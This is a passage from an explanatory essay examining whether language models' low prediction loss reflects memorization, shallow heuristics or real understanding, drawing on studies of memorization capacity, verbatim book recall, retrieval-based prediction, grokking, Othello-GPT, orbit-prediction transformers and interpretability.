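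They repeated this with larger and larger sets of sequences. The models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the number of stored bits stopped rising. The researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the sequences. Across models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

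Other experiments have produced lower figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for transformers that learned a random table of integers, and cites earlier work that found about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for models that had to store random labels. Capacity evidently depends on the kind of material, the model and its training, and 3.6 is at the high end of these estimates.

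At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits. The illustrative corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes 40.5 trillion bits to encode at a loss of 2.7 bits per token. The model therefore has room for about 0.6% of the information in its training text, or about one bit for every 60 tokens. Morris and colleagues mention training 8 billion parameters on the same amount of text as typical of recent practice, and a model of that size has room for less than 0.1%.

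This reasoning has a gap. Morris and colleagues note that they measured a lower bound, because a better training method might store more in the same weights. But no method can store more in a file than its size in bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model's file is less than 3% of the size of the compressed corpus, so the weights could hold no more than that share of it, even if none of their capacity went to grammar or anything else.

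The loss on the training text is more direct evidence for the same conclusion. A model that had stored the whole corpus would predict each token with near certainty, so its loss would be close to zero. At a loss of 2.7 bits, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 15%.

### Predicting text before storing it

A small store of passages could still account for much of a model's success if it held the right ones. The prequential code limits how much it can account for, because in a single pass through the corpus a stored passage lowers the loss only if it occurs again.

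Suppose a learner has unlimited memory but only copies passages it has already seen. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs 15.6 bits for each token of new text. To reach the example's average of 2.9 bits, it would have to copy 81% of all tokens without error. If it used word frequencies to predict new text, it might need only 10 bits for each new token, but it would still have to copy more than 70% of all tokens. Developers usually remove most duplicate documents from a training corpus, so long repeated passages can't account for anywhere near that share.

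The reasoning assumes that the model trains on the text only once. If developers train a model on Wikipedia several times, it may have stored parts of the text by the second pass. The reasoning also leaves open how much a model could gain from memorizing short stretches of text, which recur far more often than long ones.

Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages of web text, with no passage repeated. To separate storage from generalization, they counted only how many fewer bits each model needed to encode its training passages than a reference model trained on much more text. When the training set was small enough to fit within their capacity, the models stored it and did badly on new text. Once the set exceeded their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and their loss on new text fell. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a model without room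 to store passages separately has to use the same information for many of them.

The models with the largest training sets reproduced passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. A model can therefore reproduce a passage exactly without having stored it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic might complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" with the right 31 digits even if that line was not in its training text.

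Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for how well a model's loss on a passage reveals whether the passage was in its training set. The formula predicts that using the loss is no better than guessing for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a group they say includes all current language models. They checked the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If it holds for larger ones, the average training passage compresses hardly any better than a new passage of the same kind.

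Another way to check is to compress text written after a model's release. Tacconelli's compressor, Nacrith, uses a language model released in October 2024. A year later the British government published the technical report of its *English Indices of Deprivation 2025*, and Nacrith compressed the text of the report to 9.0% of its original size. Cmix, which has no pretrained language model, compressed it to 14.3%, and gzip to 27.4%. Part of Nacrith's lead comes from a component that learns a file's phrases while compressing it. A simpler compressor using the same language model reduced the text to 12.2%, still better than cmix.

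Nacrith compressed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 11.5% of its original size, slightly worse than its result on the government report, even though its model had almost certainly seen *Alice* in training. Tacconelli takes this to confirm that the compression isn't mainly due to memorization. The comparison is weak because the report is easier to compress. Gzip, which uses no information from other documents, also did much better on it than on *Alice*. The new report may also reuse some wording from earlier editions. A single document is limited evidence, but the low rates that Uncheatable Eval found for 80 models on recent text also suggest that memorization isn't the main cause.

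AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that were still open when their training text ended, so they can't have copied the solutions from it. This is strong evidence that the systems do more than replay stored text, but it is harder to tell how much next-token prediction contributed. Developers also give these systems post-training, which rewards good answers, and the systems can work on a problem at length before answering. Next-token training may have supplied the facts and techniques, and post-training much of the skill in combining them.

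### Novels in the weights

Models could still store a lot of text by rote. A novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes, to encode at 2.7 bits per token. A capacity of 252 billion bits is enough for only 0.6% of the corpus, but that is more than 900,000 such novels.

Cooper and colleagues examined 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They counted a 50-token passage as stored if the model gave its exact wording a probability of at least 0.1% given the preceding text. This standard is demanding because 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose, at 2.7 bits per token, have a surprisal of 135 bits, or a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁰. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to about 10 bits.

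Most of the models stored little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, stored *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost in full. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
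|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had stored about 0.6% of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled from Books3. (The match with the 0.6% calculated from the model's capacity is a coincidence.) Even with an average this low, the model could easily have stored a few books in full.

As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these, a novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the standard. No other passage had a probability above one in 10¹⁵. A general command of English prose doesn't produce probabilities as high as those for *Harry Potter*, so they must come from the training text.

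The same is true of at least some commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that some reproduced long parts of some books almost word for word, although most trials yielded 10% of a book or less.

### Why models store some passages and not others

Duplicates explain much of this unevenness, as description length shows. Storing a 50-token passage takes about 135 bits of a model's capacity and saves about 135 bits each time the passage occurs, so it gains nothing if the passage occurs once but saves about 1.35 million bits if it occurs 10,000 times. The best possible compressor of the web would therefore store the Lord's Prayer verbatim. Storing such a passage is good compression, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything besides the words.

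The ordinary training loss doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights, but the model's limited capacity has a similar effect to counting them. Training raises a passage's probability further each time the passage recurs, while a passage that occurs once competes for the same weights with trillions of other tokens.

Cooper and colleagues have a clear example of this in their results for Phi 4, a model that Microsoft didn't train on whole copyrighted books. They tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Ta-Nehisi Coates's book of essays. Phi 4 gave high probabilities to passages in only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Those words appear all over the web, so the model could learn them without seeing the book.

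Popularity probably also explains the gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. Fans often quote *Harry Potter*, and many web pages contain long excerpts. Popularity may explain the gap between the two Llama models as well. They are almost the same size, but the later one trained on about ten times as much text, which would have contained more copies and quotations of the book. These are guesses, since nobody outside Meta can count the copies. Cooper and colleagues say it is not fully understood why a model stores one text and not another.

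Duplication also makes results on well-known texts hard to interpret, because the internet contains many copies of *Alice* and of the Wikipedia extracts used in the compression contests.

### What lookup can do for prediction

Long passages seldom recur in a corpus without duplicates, but short runs of tokens often do. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a program can predict the next token by looking up these runs. The program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text so far that also occurs in a stored corpus, counts which tokens followed that run in the corpus, and turns the counts into probabilities.

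With a corpus of 360 billion tokens, the program gave the correct next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases. Liu and colleagues had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, so the program couldn't find the same document and copy what came next. The median matching run was only six tokens long. When at least 15 tokens matched, the program was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun, but bad at supplying facts, such as whose name should come next.

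On its own, this program can't compress text at all. If the next token never followed the matching run in the corpus, its probability is zero and its surprisal infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed the lookup with a neural model:

P = λ × P(lookup) + (1 − λ) × P(neural)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture had a perplexity up to 73% lower than the neural model alone, which amounts to a saving of 1.9 bits per token, and the lookup helped even a model with 70 billion parameters. The saving shows that repetition accounts for some of the predictability of text, and that the neural models had not captured all of it. But the lookup needs an enormous store. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so 360 billion tokens take about 2.5 TB, 18 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

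*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced a less literal form of lookup, the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. For each position in a stored text, a neural network turns the preceding words into a long list of numbers, and the kNN-LM stores that list with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored lists closest to the list for the current text and raises the probability of the tokens stored with them. It can therefore find a passage with a similar meaning but different wording. This makes it a mixture of rote storage and learning, since the network has to learn which passages are alike.

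Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) asked in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* whether lowering perplexity in this way also improves other abilities. They gave three open-weight models either a store of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews or a store of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems.

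| Test | Model alone | With the Wikipedia store | With the mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Perplexity on mathematics textbooks (lower is better) | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| HotpotQA score (higher is better) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K score (higher is better) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |

Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. The stores also helped a little with simple tasks such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. On most of the reasoning tests they made no difference or made results worse, even where the store contained the relevant facts. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The lookup found actors from *Stargate SG-1*, but it couldn't combine the two facts, which were in separate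 paragraphs.

Geng and colleagues then made the task easier by ensuring that the retrieved tokens always included the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the perplexity of the answers fell from 158 to 8, a reduction of more than 4 bits per word. The score rose only from 25 to 50, so the model still did poorly on about half of the test even when the answer was among the retrieved tokens.

Most of the differences in the table are small, and the models are old. Other systems retrieve whole documents for the model to read before it answers, which may work better than adjusting the probability of one token at a time. But the experiment separates loss from reasoning, which usually improve together in training. A developer can lower a model's loss by giving it more text to look things up in, but the model's reasoning may not improve.

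### The blurry JPEG

The writer Ted Chiang made the best-known comparison of a language model to a store of text in his essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". JPEG is a lossy format, so in this comparison a model's answers are reconstructions from a degraded copy of the web.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to these comparisons in *The Fallacy of Compression*. He grants that "compression" is accurate in the computer scientist's sense, but thinks it misleads everyone else. People treat a JPEG or an MP3 as equivalent to the original, and the format discards the same kinds of detail from every file according to fixed rules. A language model stores some passages word for word and not others, and it is hard to predict which. Sag therefore argues that calling training "compression" doesn't show how much detail the model has kept.

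The figures from Cooper and colleagues support Sag on this point. JPEG compression loses detail fairly evenly across an image, whereas Llama 3.1 70B retains almost all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

Another problem with the comparison is that, for nearly all pages, the weights don't have room for even a blurry copy. At one bit for every 60 tokens, a page of 600 tokens has an average share of 10 bits, which is only enough to pick out one item from a list of about a thousand. Even at the full 16 bits per weight, the share would be only 45 bits. Whatever the model has kept from most pages must be something that those pages have in common with many others.

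### Between a table and understanding

Philosophers have nicknamed Block's machine "Blockhead". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that language models are not literally Blockheads, because their storage is limited and they produce text that doesn't occur in their training corpus. They add that sceptics can take a more sophisticated position, that a model interpolates between stored examples, and so does well on cases that resemble its training text and fails on those that don't. The evidence for this view is that small changes in a problem's wording can sometimes make a model's performance collapse.

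Block described something between a lookup table and a mind. He suggested that a machine with a fairly small stock of stored conversations and a set of tricks might pass for an ordinary, inattentive person. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program detected the word "father" and might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The same trick works for sentences about fathers that nobody has stored. It is a regularity in conversation that takes very few bits to state and carries over to new text, yet the program that used it had no knowledge of fathers.

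Evidence against rote storage doesn't show whether a model has learned tricks like this or something better. Addition shows how much we can infer from size. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to five digits has 10 billion entries of about 18 bits each, which would fill about 70% of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters. With six digits, the table would need more than 80 times the model's capacity. A model that can reliably add six-digit numbers must therefore have a method that is shorter than the table.

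That method could be the one children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying the one. It could also be a set of shortcuts, such as one rule for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer, that works for most sums but fails when there are many digits to carry. Either would fit in the weights and lower the loss on sums outside the training data. To tell such possibilities apart, Millière and Buckner recommend testing the model on new problems designed to make shortcuts fail, and examining the network's internal workings to find out what produces its answers.

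## Which regularities a good predictor learns

The uncertainty about how a model does addition applies to premises 3 and 4 in general. A model that compresses new text well must have captured some regularity, but that regularity may not be a fact about the world, and the model may be unable to apply it to anything else.

### Structure and noise

A two-part code already separates the pattern in the data, which goes into the model, from the details, which go into the rest of the code. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed varying the number of bits allowed for the model and seeing how short the rest could become. With m bits for the model, the shortest code for the data x is

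h(m) = min log₂ 1/P(x), over all models P with K(P) ≤ m

For the coin that landed heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, stating the bias takes seven bits and shortens the data from 1,000 bits to 881. That bias is the structure in the data. A bigger model can only record parts of that particular sequence, which are noise, and each extra bit saves at most one bit of data.

Kolmogorov's function puts no limit on how long a model may run. By its standard, Mahoney's encrypted file of zeros contains a little structure and no noise, although nobody without the key could tell it from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore considers only programs that compute their probabilities within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that minimizes

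|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and the time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to that learner. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much time-bounded entropy as its length allows.

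Cellular automata show how much the two quantities can differ. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps, and each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives an output for each of the eight possible combinations, so it takes eight bits to state. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps ahead from its current state.

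| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The cellular automaton rule 15 produces repetitive patterns that a network learns at once, and rule 30 produces apparent noise. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways, which gives a network a lot to learn.

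Measuring epiplexity requires estimating how much information a trained network contains. The area under the loss curve gives one estimate. A stricter method is to train a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher. If a sender and receiver both have the student, the sender only has to transmit the information that the teacher's predictions add to the student's. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits per step on average, which shrinks as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

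Under the same computing limit, web text had the most epiplexity of three kinds of data, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information.

### More structure with a worse loss

The prediction loss measures the randomness that remains, so two models trained on different data can have the same loss after learning very different amounts. An experiment with records of chess games showed this using two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. A network given the moves first only has to carry them out to get the position, while a network given the position first has to work out how a game could have led to it.

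The harder format gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both networks further on new tasks. The network that had started from final positions solved chess puzzles about as well as the other, but was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

The experiment compares two datasets, so it doesn't show that a lower loss on the same text goes with less learning. Epiplexity measures only how much structure a network has extracted, and that structure may be useless for a given task.

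The reversed chess games resemble Sutskever's detective novel. An author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to infer the murderer from them. A good predictor may therefore need methods that played no part in producing the text. In one test, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of how often each symbol follows each other one, and the network received the table with some entries missing. It learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the others from the sequence so far. Its loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both, although the program that generated the sequences didn't estimate anything.

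But working backwards can take a lot of computing. In another test, the network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with h cells of the starting row hidden. The computing needed to reach the minimum loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network had to check all 2^h possibilities. If a novel's clues hid the culprit that well, no realistic amount of training would teach a network to identify the culprit.

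### From grammar to rare facts

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Kolmogorov's structure function to predict the order in which language models learn. A model with only a few bits should use them for grammar, which saves bits in every sentence. With more bits, it should add facts that come up often, and then rarer ones. After that, it can only memorize noise, such as which of several equivalent wordings a writer happened to choose.

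To make this precise, they assume that each sentence expresses a piece of knowledge by means of a fixed grammar, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. Suppose a corpus has n − 1 sentences so far about K different topics, and topic k has come up Nₖ times. The next sentence is about topic k with probability

(Nₖ − α) / (n − 1 + β)

and about a new topic with probability (β + αK) / (n − 1 + β), where α and β are constants. With α = 0.5, β = 1, and 100 sentences about 10 topics, a topic that has come up 40 times has a 39% chance of coming up again, and the chance of a new topic is 6%. Popular topics become more popular, but new ones never stop appearing.

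Pan and colleagues prove a limit on the best possible learner's excess loss per sentence after N sentences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the part due to grammar shrinks as 1/N and the part due to knowledge shrinks as 1/N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much text cuts the grammar part by a factor of 100 and the knowledge part by a factor of 10.

Researchers tested the theory by training models on facts about individuals, a few of whom appeared very often and most only rarely. At first the loss fell for all the facts together, as expected while a model is learning grammar. It then fell fastest for the most common facts, followed by the rarer ones. Small models learned only the common facts. Below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size, a model failed to learn a fact even with sufficient training.

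When every person appeared equally often in the data, the loss hardly changed as models grew until they reached a critical size, where it dropped sharply. The smooth improvement seen in language models may therefore depend on some facts appearing more often than others in ordinary text.

This gives premise 4 limited support, since facts are among the regularities that lower the loss. But a model could save many bits by learning all of these facts as separate entries, such as a list of people's birthplaces, without learning how they are connected.

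### A clock with 113 hours

Researchers have watched a small network go from memorizing a list of answers to using a rule. The task was modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the experiment, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on examples of addition on a clock with 113 hours. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Listing the answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line.

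The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network added numbers modulo 113 by examining its weights and intervening on them. The network converted each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full turn, and added the angles using standard trigonometric formulas. For 55 + 71, the angles add up to 126 steps, which is one full turn plus 13 steps, so the network gets 13 without dividing by 113.

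To pick an answer to a + b, the network gives each candidate c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is 1 for the correct answer. When k is 1, the neighbouring answer 14 scores 0.998, so the correct one barely wins. When k is 40, 14 scores only −0.61, but now 61 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 13, about 0.39 for 14 and about 0.11 for 61. These values of k are only illustrative, and with just two of them a few wrong answers still come close, such as 16 with 1.91. The network combined five values of k, which left only the correct answer with a high score on all of them.

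At various points in training, the researchers disabled either this mechanism or everything else in the network. They found that the mechanism had formed while the network was still relying on memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums peaked only later, as training removed the memorized answers from the weights. Beckmann and Queloz also cite 2024 work by DeMoss and colleagues on networks that grok. The complexity of such a network, measurable by description length, rises while the network memorizes and falls just as it starts to generalize.

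This is a very clear example of a shorter description bringing a general method with it. But the networks grokked only when training penalized large weights as well as prediction loss on the training examples. The penalty on weights had an effect similar to counting the model's bits in a two-part code. A language model that reads most of its text only once gains less from memorizing, so it may need the penalty less.

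### The board behind the moves

In modular addition, the network's input contains everything that matters for the answer. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", and it learned to predict legal moves without being given a board or the rules.

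The board would be a useful summary for a predictor to compute, since it determines which moves are legal and takes only about 101 bits to describe. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to test whether Othello-GPT computes it. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates some fact from the numbers inside a network. Earlier attempts to detect black and white discs with linear probes had failed. Nanda and colleagues instead looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and their 64 probes, one per square, recovered the whole board with nearly perfect accuracy.

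A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's internal numbers to change the state of a square, for example from "mine" to "empty". The network's moves then changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it used this information to choose them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board to learn a new task. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on small sets of labelled games. Games with different move orders can reach the same position, so a network that relies on the board should give those games the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an identical one without that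 earlier training scored 0.71.

Othello training helped other types of network, but they still scored only between 0.56 and 0.68. Although random labels are an odd thing for a network to learn, the networks that did better on these tests also tended to do better on natural questions about the board, such as which player has more discs.

When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the Othello board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had recovered only as much of the position as they needed for the next move. Discs that don't affect the next move may matter later, but a predictor can go back to the full list of moves each time, so it doesn't need to keep a complete board.

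These results are compatible with Nanda's, since a network can represent the board and use that representation to choose moves without using it for other tasks. But they weaken the case for inferring from good predictions that a network has learned a general-purpose model of the game.

### Orbits without gravity

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes in New York. The model gave valid directions, but those directions implied an impossible street map. The 2025 paper tests whether a model can also predict well in physics without learning the regularity behind the data, which in this case is a famous law.

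Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. For solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

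They then trained it further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and

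F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search did not cause the earlier failure.

A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so one could object that the network couldn't have learned the masses from the positions. But in the larger test, it also received the true force at two points in each new system, which should have been enough to determine the masses. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still didn't find Newton's law.

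Training may have put little pressure on the network to learn Newton's law. Every orbit in its data was an ellipse, so once it had worked out the ellipse's size, shape and timing, the law could hardly improve its predictions. Planets do move in ellipses, so this network satisfies premises 3 and 4 as they stand, but it did not learn the deeper regularity that would have let it answer a new question.

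### Kepler's network and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the representations of neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those of distant ones, so the network has to learn which intervals are close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for reading positions from its token representations had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, a poor basis for calculating distances.

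Liu and colleagues gave the network numerical coordinates instead of tokens. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small mistakes wouldn't build up when it predicted many steps ahead. It then predicted better than the best version with tokens, but it didn't represent forces precisely until they restricted it to the last two positions.

| Quantity the probe looked for | R² with the last 2 positions | R² with the last 100 positions |
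|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a short context, the network came close to Newton's approach of predicting motion from forces. When the context was long, it fitted an ellipse to the path so far, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The better predictor in this experiment therefore represented the forces less precisely.

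The success with two positions is also less impressive than it looks, because the network had to compute something very close to the force to predict at all. Two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, and predicting the next position then requires only the planet's acceleration. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the location. In Vafa's data the suns had different masses, and two positions wouldn't have been enough to determine a sun's pull.

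Liu and colleagues also looked for forces with probes, while Vafa and colleagues retrained their network to predict them. Probing is an easier test to pass because it only requires the information to be present. Still, their reply shows that the original failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. Which regularity a network learns depends on the format of the data and how much of the past the network can use, as well as on how well it predicts.

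### Bags of heuristics

A predictor can also learn what researchers call a "bag of heuristics", which falls between a table of memorized answers and a single law. It is a large collection of narrow rules that each work in some situations and together give good predictions. Preliminary work suggests that such rules partly make up Othello-GPT's representation of the board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, some of them apply only if a player has just moved to one particular square, such as A4, and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. The same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another rule. Other parts of the network track how late it is in the game and favour moves that are common at that stage.

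A collection of heuristics can compress data very well. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and saves a hundredth of a bit on each of a million tokens. It saves 10,000 bits in total, ten times its own length, and so does each further rule like it. A single law that replaced thousands of these rules would shorten the description further, but training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the loss rather than searching for the shortest program.

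Limited computing power is another reason for a network to learn many rules when one would be enough. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compares two ways of predicting the cellular automaton with rule 54. One network had to give the final row directly, while the other could write out the rows in between and so apply the eight-bit rule repeatedly. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and it contained more structure as its training budget grew, probably because it was learning how the various moving shapes behave and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself.

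A collection of rules may be the best description available to a learner that lacks the compute to simulate every step. People forecast the weather this way, using fronts and pressure systems rather than individual molecules. Such rules can be real knowledge about the world, but they aren't guaranteed to hold outside the conditions in which they were useful, so a single law is easier to trust in a new situation.

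Language models also seem to add numbers with a bag of heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 computes 36 + 59. Part of the network estimates that the answer is about 92, and other parts determine its final digits. Together they produce 95. This method is far shorter than a table of sums, but quite unlike a single procedure that works for numbers of any length.

### From small networks to large ones

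The modular addition and Othello experiments show that training on prediction can give a network a general method or a model of something that isn't directly in its data. The orbit experiments show that excellent predictions don't guarantee this. None of these experiments shows how often large language models learn the deeper regularity, because each small network was trained on one narrow kind of data, and its designers could decide exactly which shortcuts would work.

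Large models also train on explanations. The orbit network trained only on positions, but a language model's training text includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law and solved problems about satellites, tides and falling objects. One representation of gravity that helps predict all of this text could save more bits than a separate set of tricks for each topic. Training may therefore favor learning the law more strongly in large models than it did in the orbit network, though stating a law is easier than applying it correctly to a new case.

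The most direct evidence comes from looking inside large models. Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, each a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a particular subject. One responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it, and only weakly to similar landmarks. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and even named it when asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

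Claude 3 Sonnet has learned much more than which words follow which, since the same feature covers descriptions with no words in common. But it was also trained on images and received post-training, so we can't attribute this to next-token prediction on text alone. Researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity from a small number of patterns at a time, and critics have found that some of these patterns are only statistical artefacts.

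Researchers have also traced how models recall facts. When a model reads "Golden Gate Bridge", some of its layers add associated information, such as the city the bridge is in, which later steps can use. Others have found features in Llama 2 for latitude, longitude and historical periods. These are facts about the world in the sense premise 4 requires, and a model that has them can use them in sentences it has never seen.

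Other mechanisms are just as general but don't represent anything about the world. An induction head, for example, completes repeated sequences. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a document, the mechanism raises the probability of "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. One part of the network records which token came before each token, and another finds where the current token last appeared and copies what came next. The mechanism works equally well on repeated random strings, and it can save bits in almost any document.

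Several mechanisms often work on the same prediction at once. For the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway in Claude 3.5 favours sports in general because of the words "plays" and "sport", while another starts from the name and favours basketball. Beckmann and Queloz think language models normally solve problems with such parallel mechanisms, and they don't think a lack of simplicity rules out understanding.

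A model's behaviour is harder to predict when it has a sound method but doesn't always follow it. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's logical form, whatever its subject. But other mechanisms respond to whether the conclusion is plausible, and they can override the first. The model readily accepts a valid argument that apples are fruits, but is less likely to accept an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

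## Whether lower prediction loss means greater ability

Most people judge a model by what it can do. Jack Rae claims that better compressors acquire more general capabilities, and anyone can test this by comparing the prediction loss and test scores of the same models. The comparison doesn't settle whether ability amounts to understanding.

### Thirty models on a line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They scored about thirty publicly available models on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They then measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode text from the same area, such as Python code for the programming tests. Average scores fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95 (−1 would be a perfect straight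 line).

This is an impressive result for a measure that uses no questions or marking. *Agentic System as Compressor* cites it as a sign that compression is a useful measure of intelligence. But the result doesn't show that better compression made the models better at the tests.

Lower loss and greater ability may simply have common causes. Training a bigger model on more text lowers its loss and raises its scores, and a developer who can afford that can usually also afford cleaner data and better engineers. To isolate the effect of loss, researchers have to change only the loss, or hold it fixed while changing other things. Geng and colleagues came close to changing only the loss with their stores of text, which lowered perplexity without improving reasoning.

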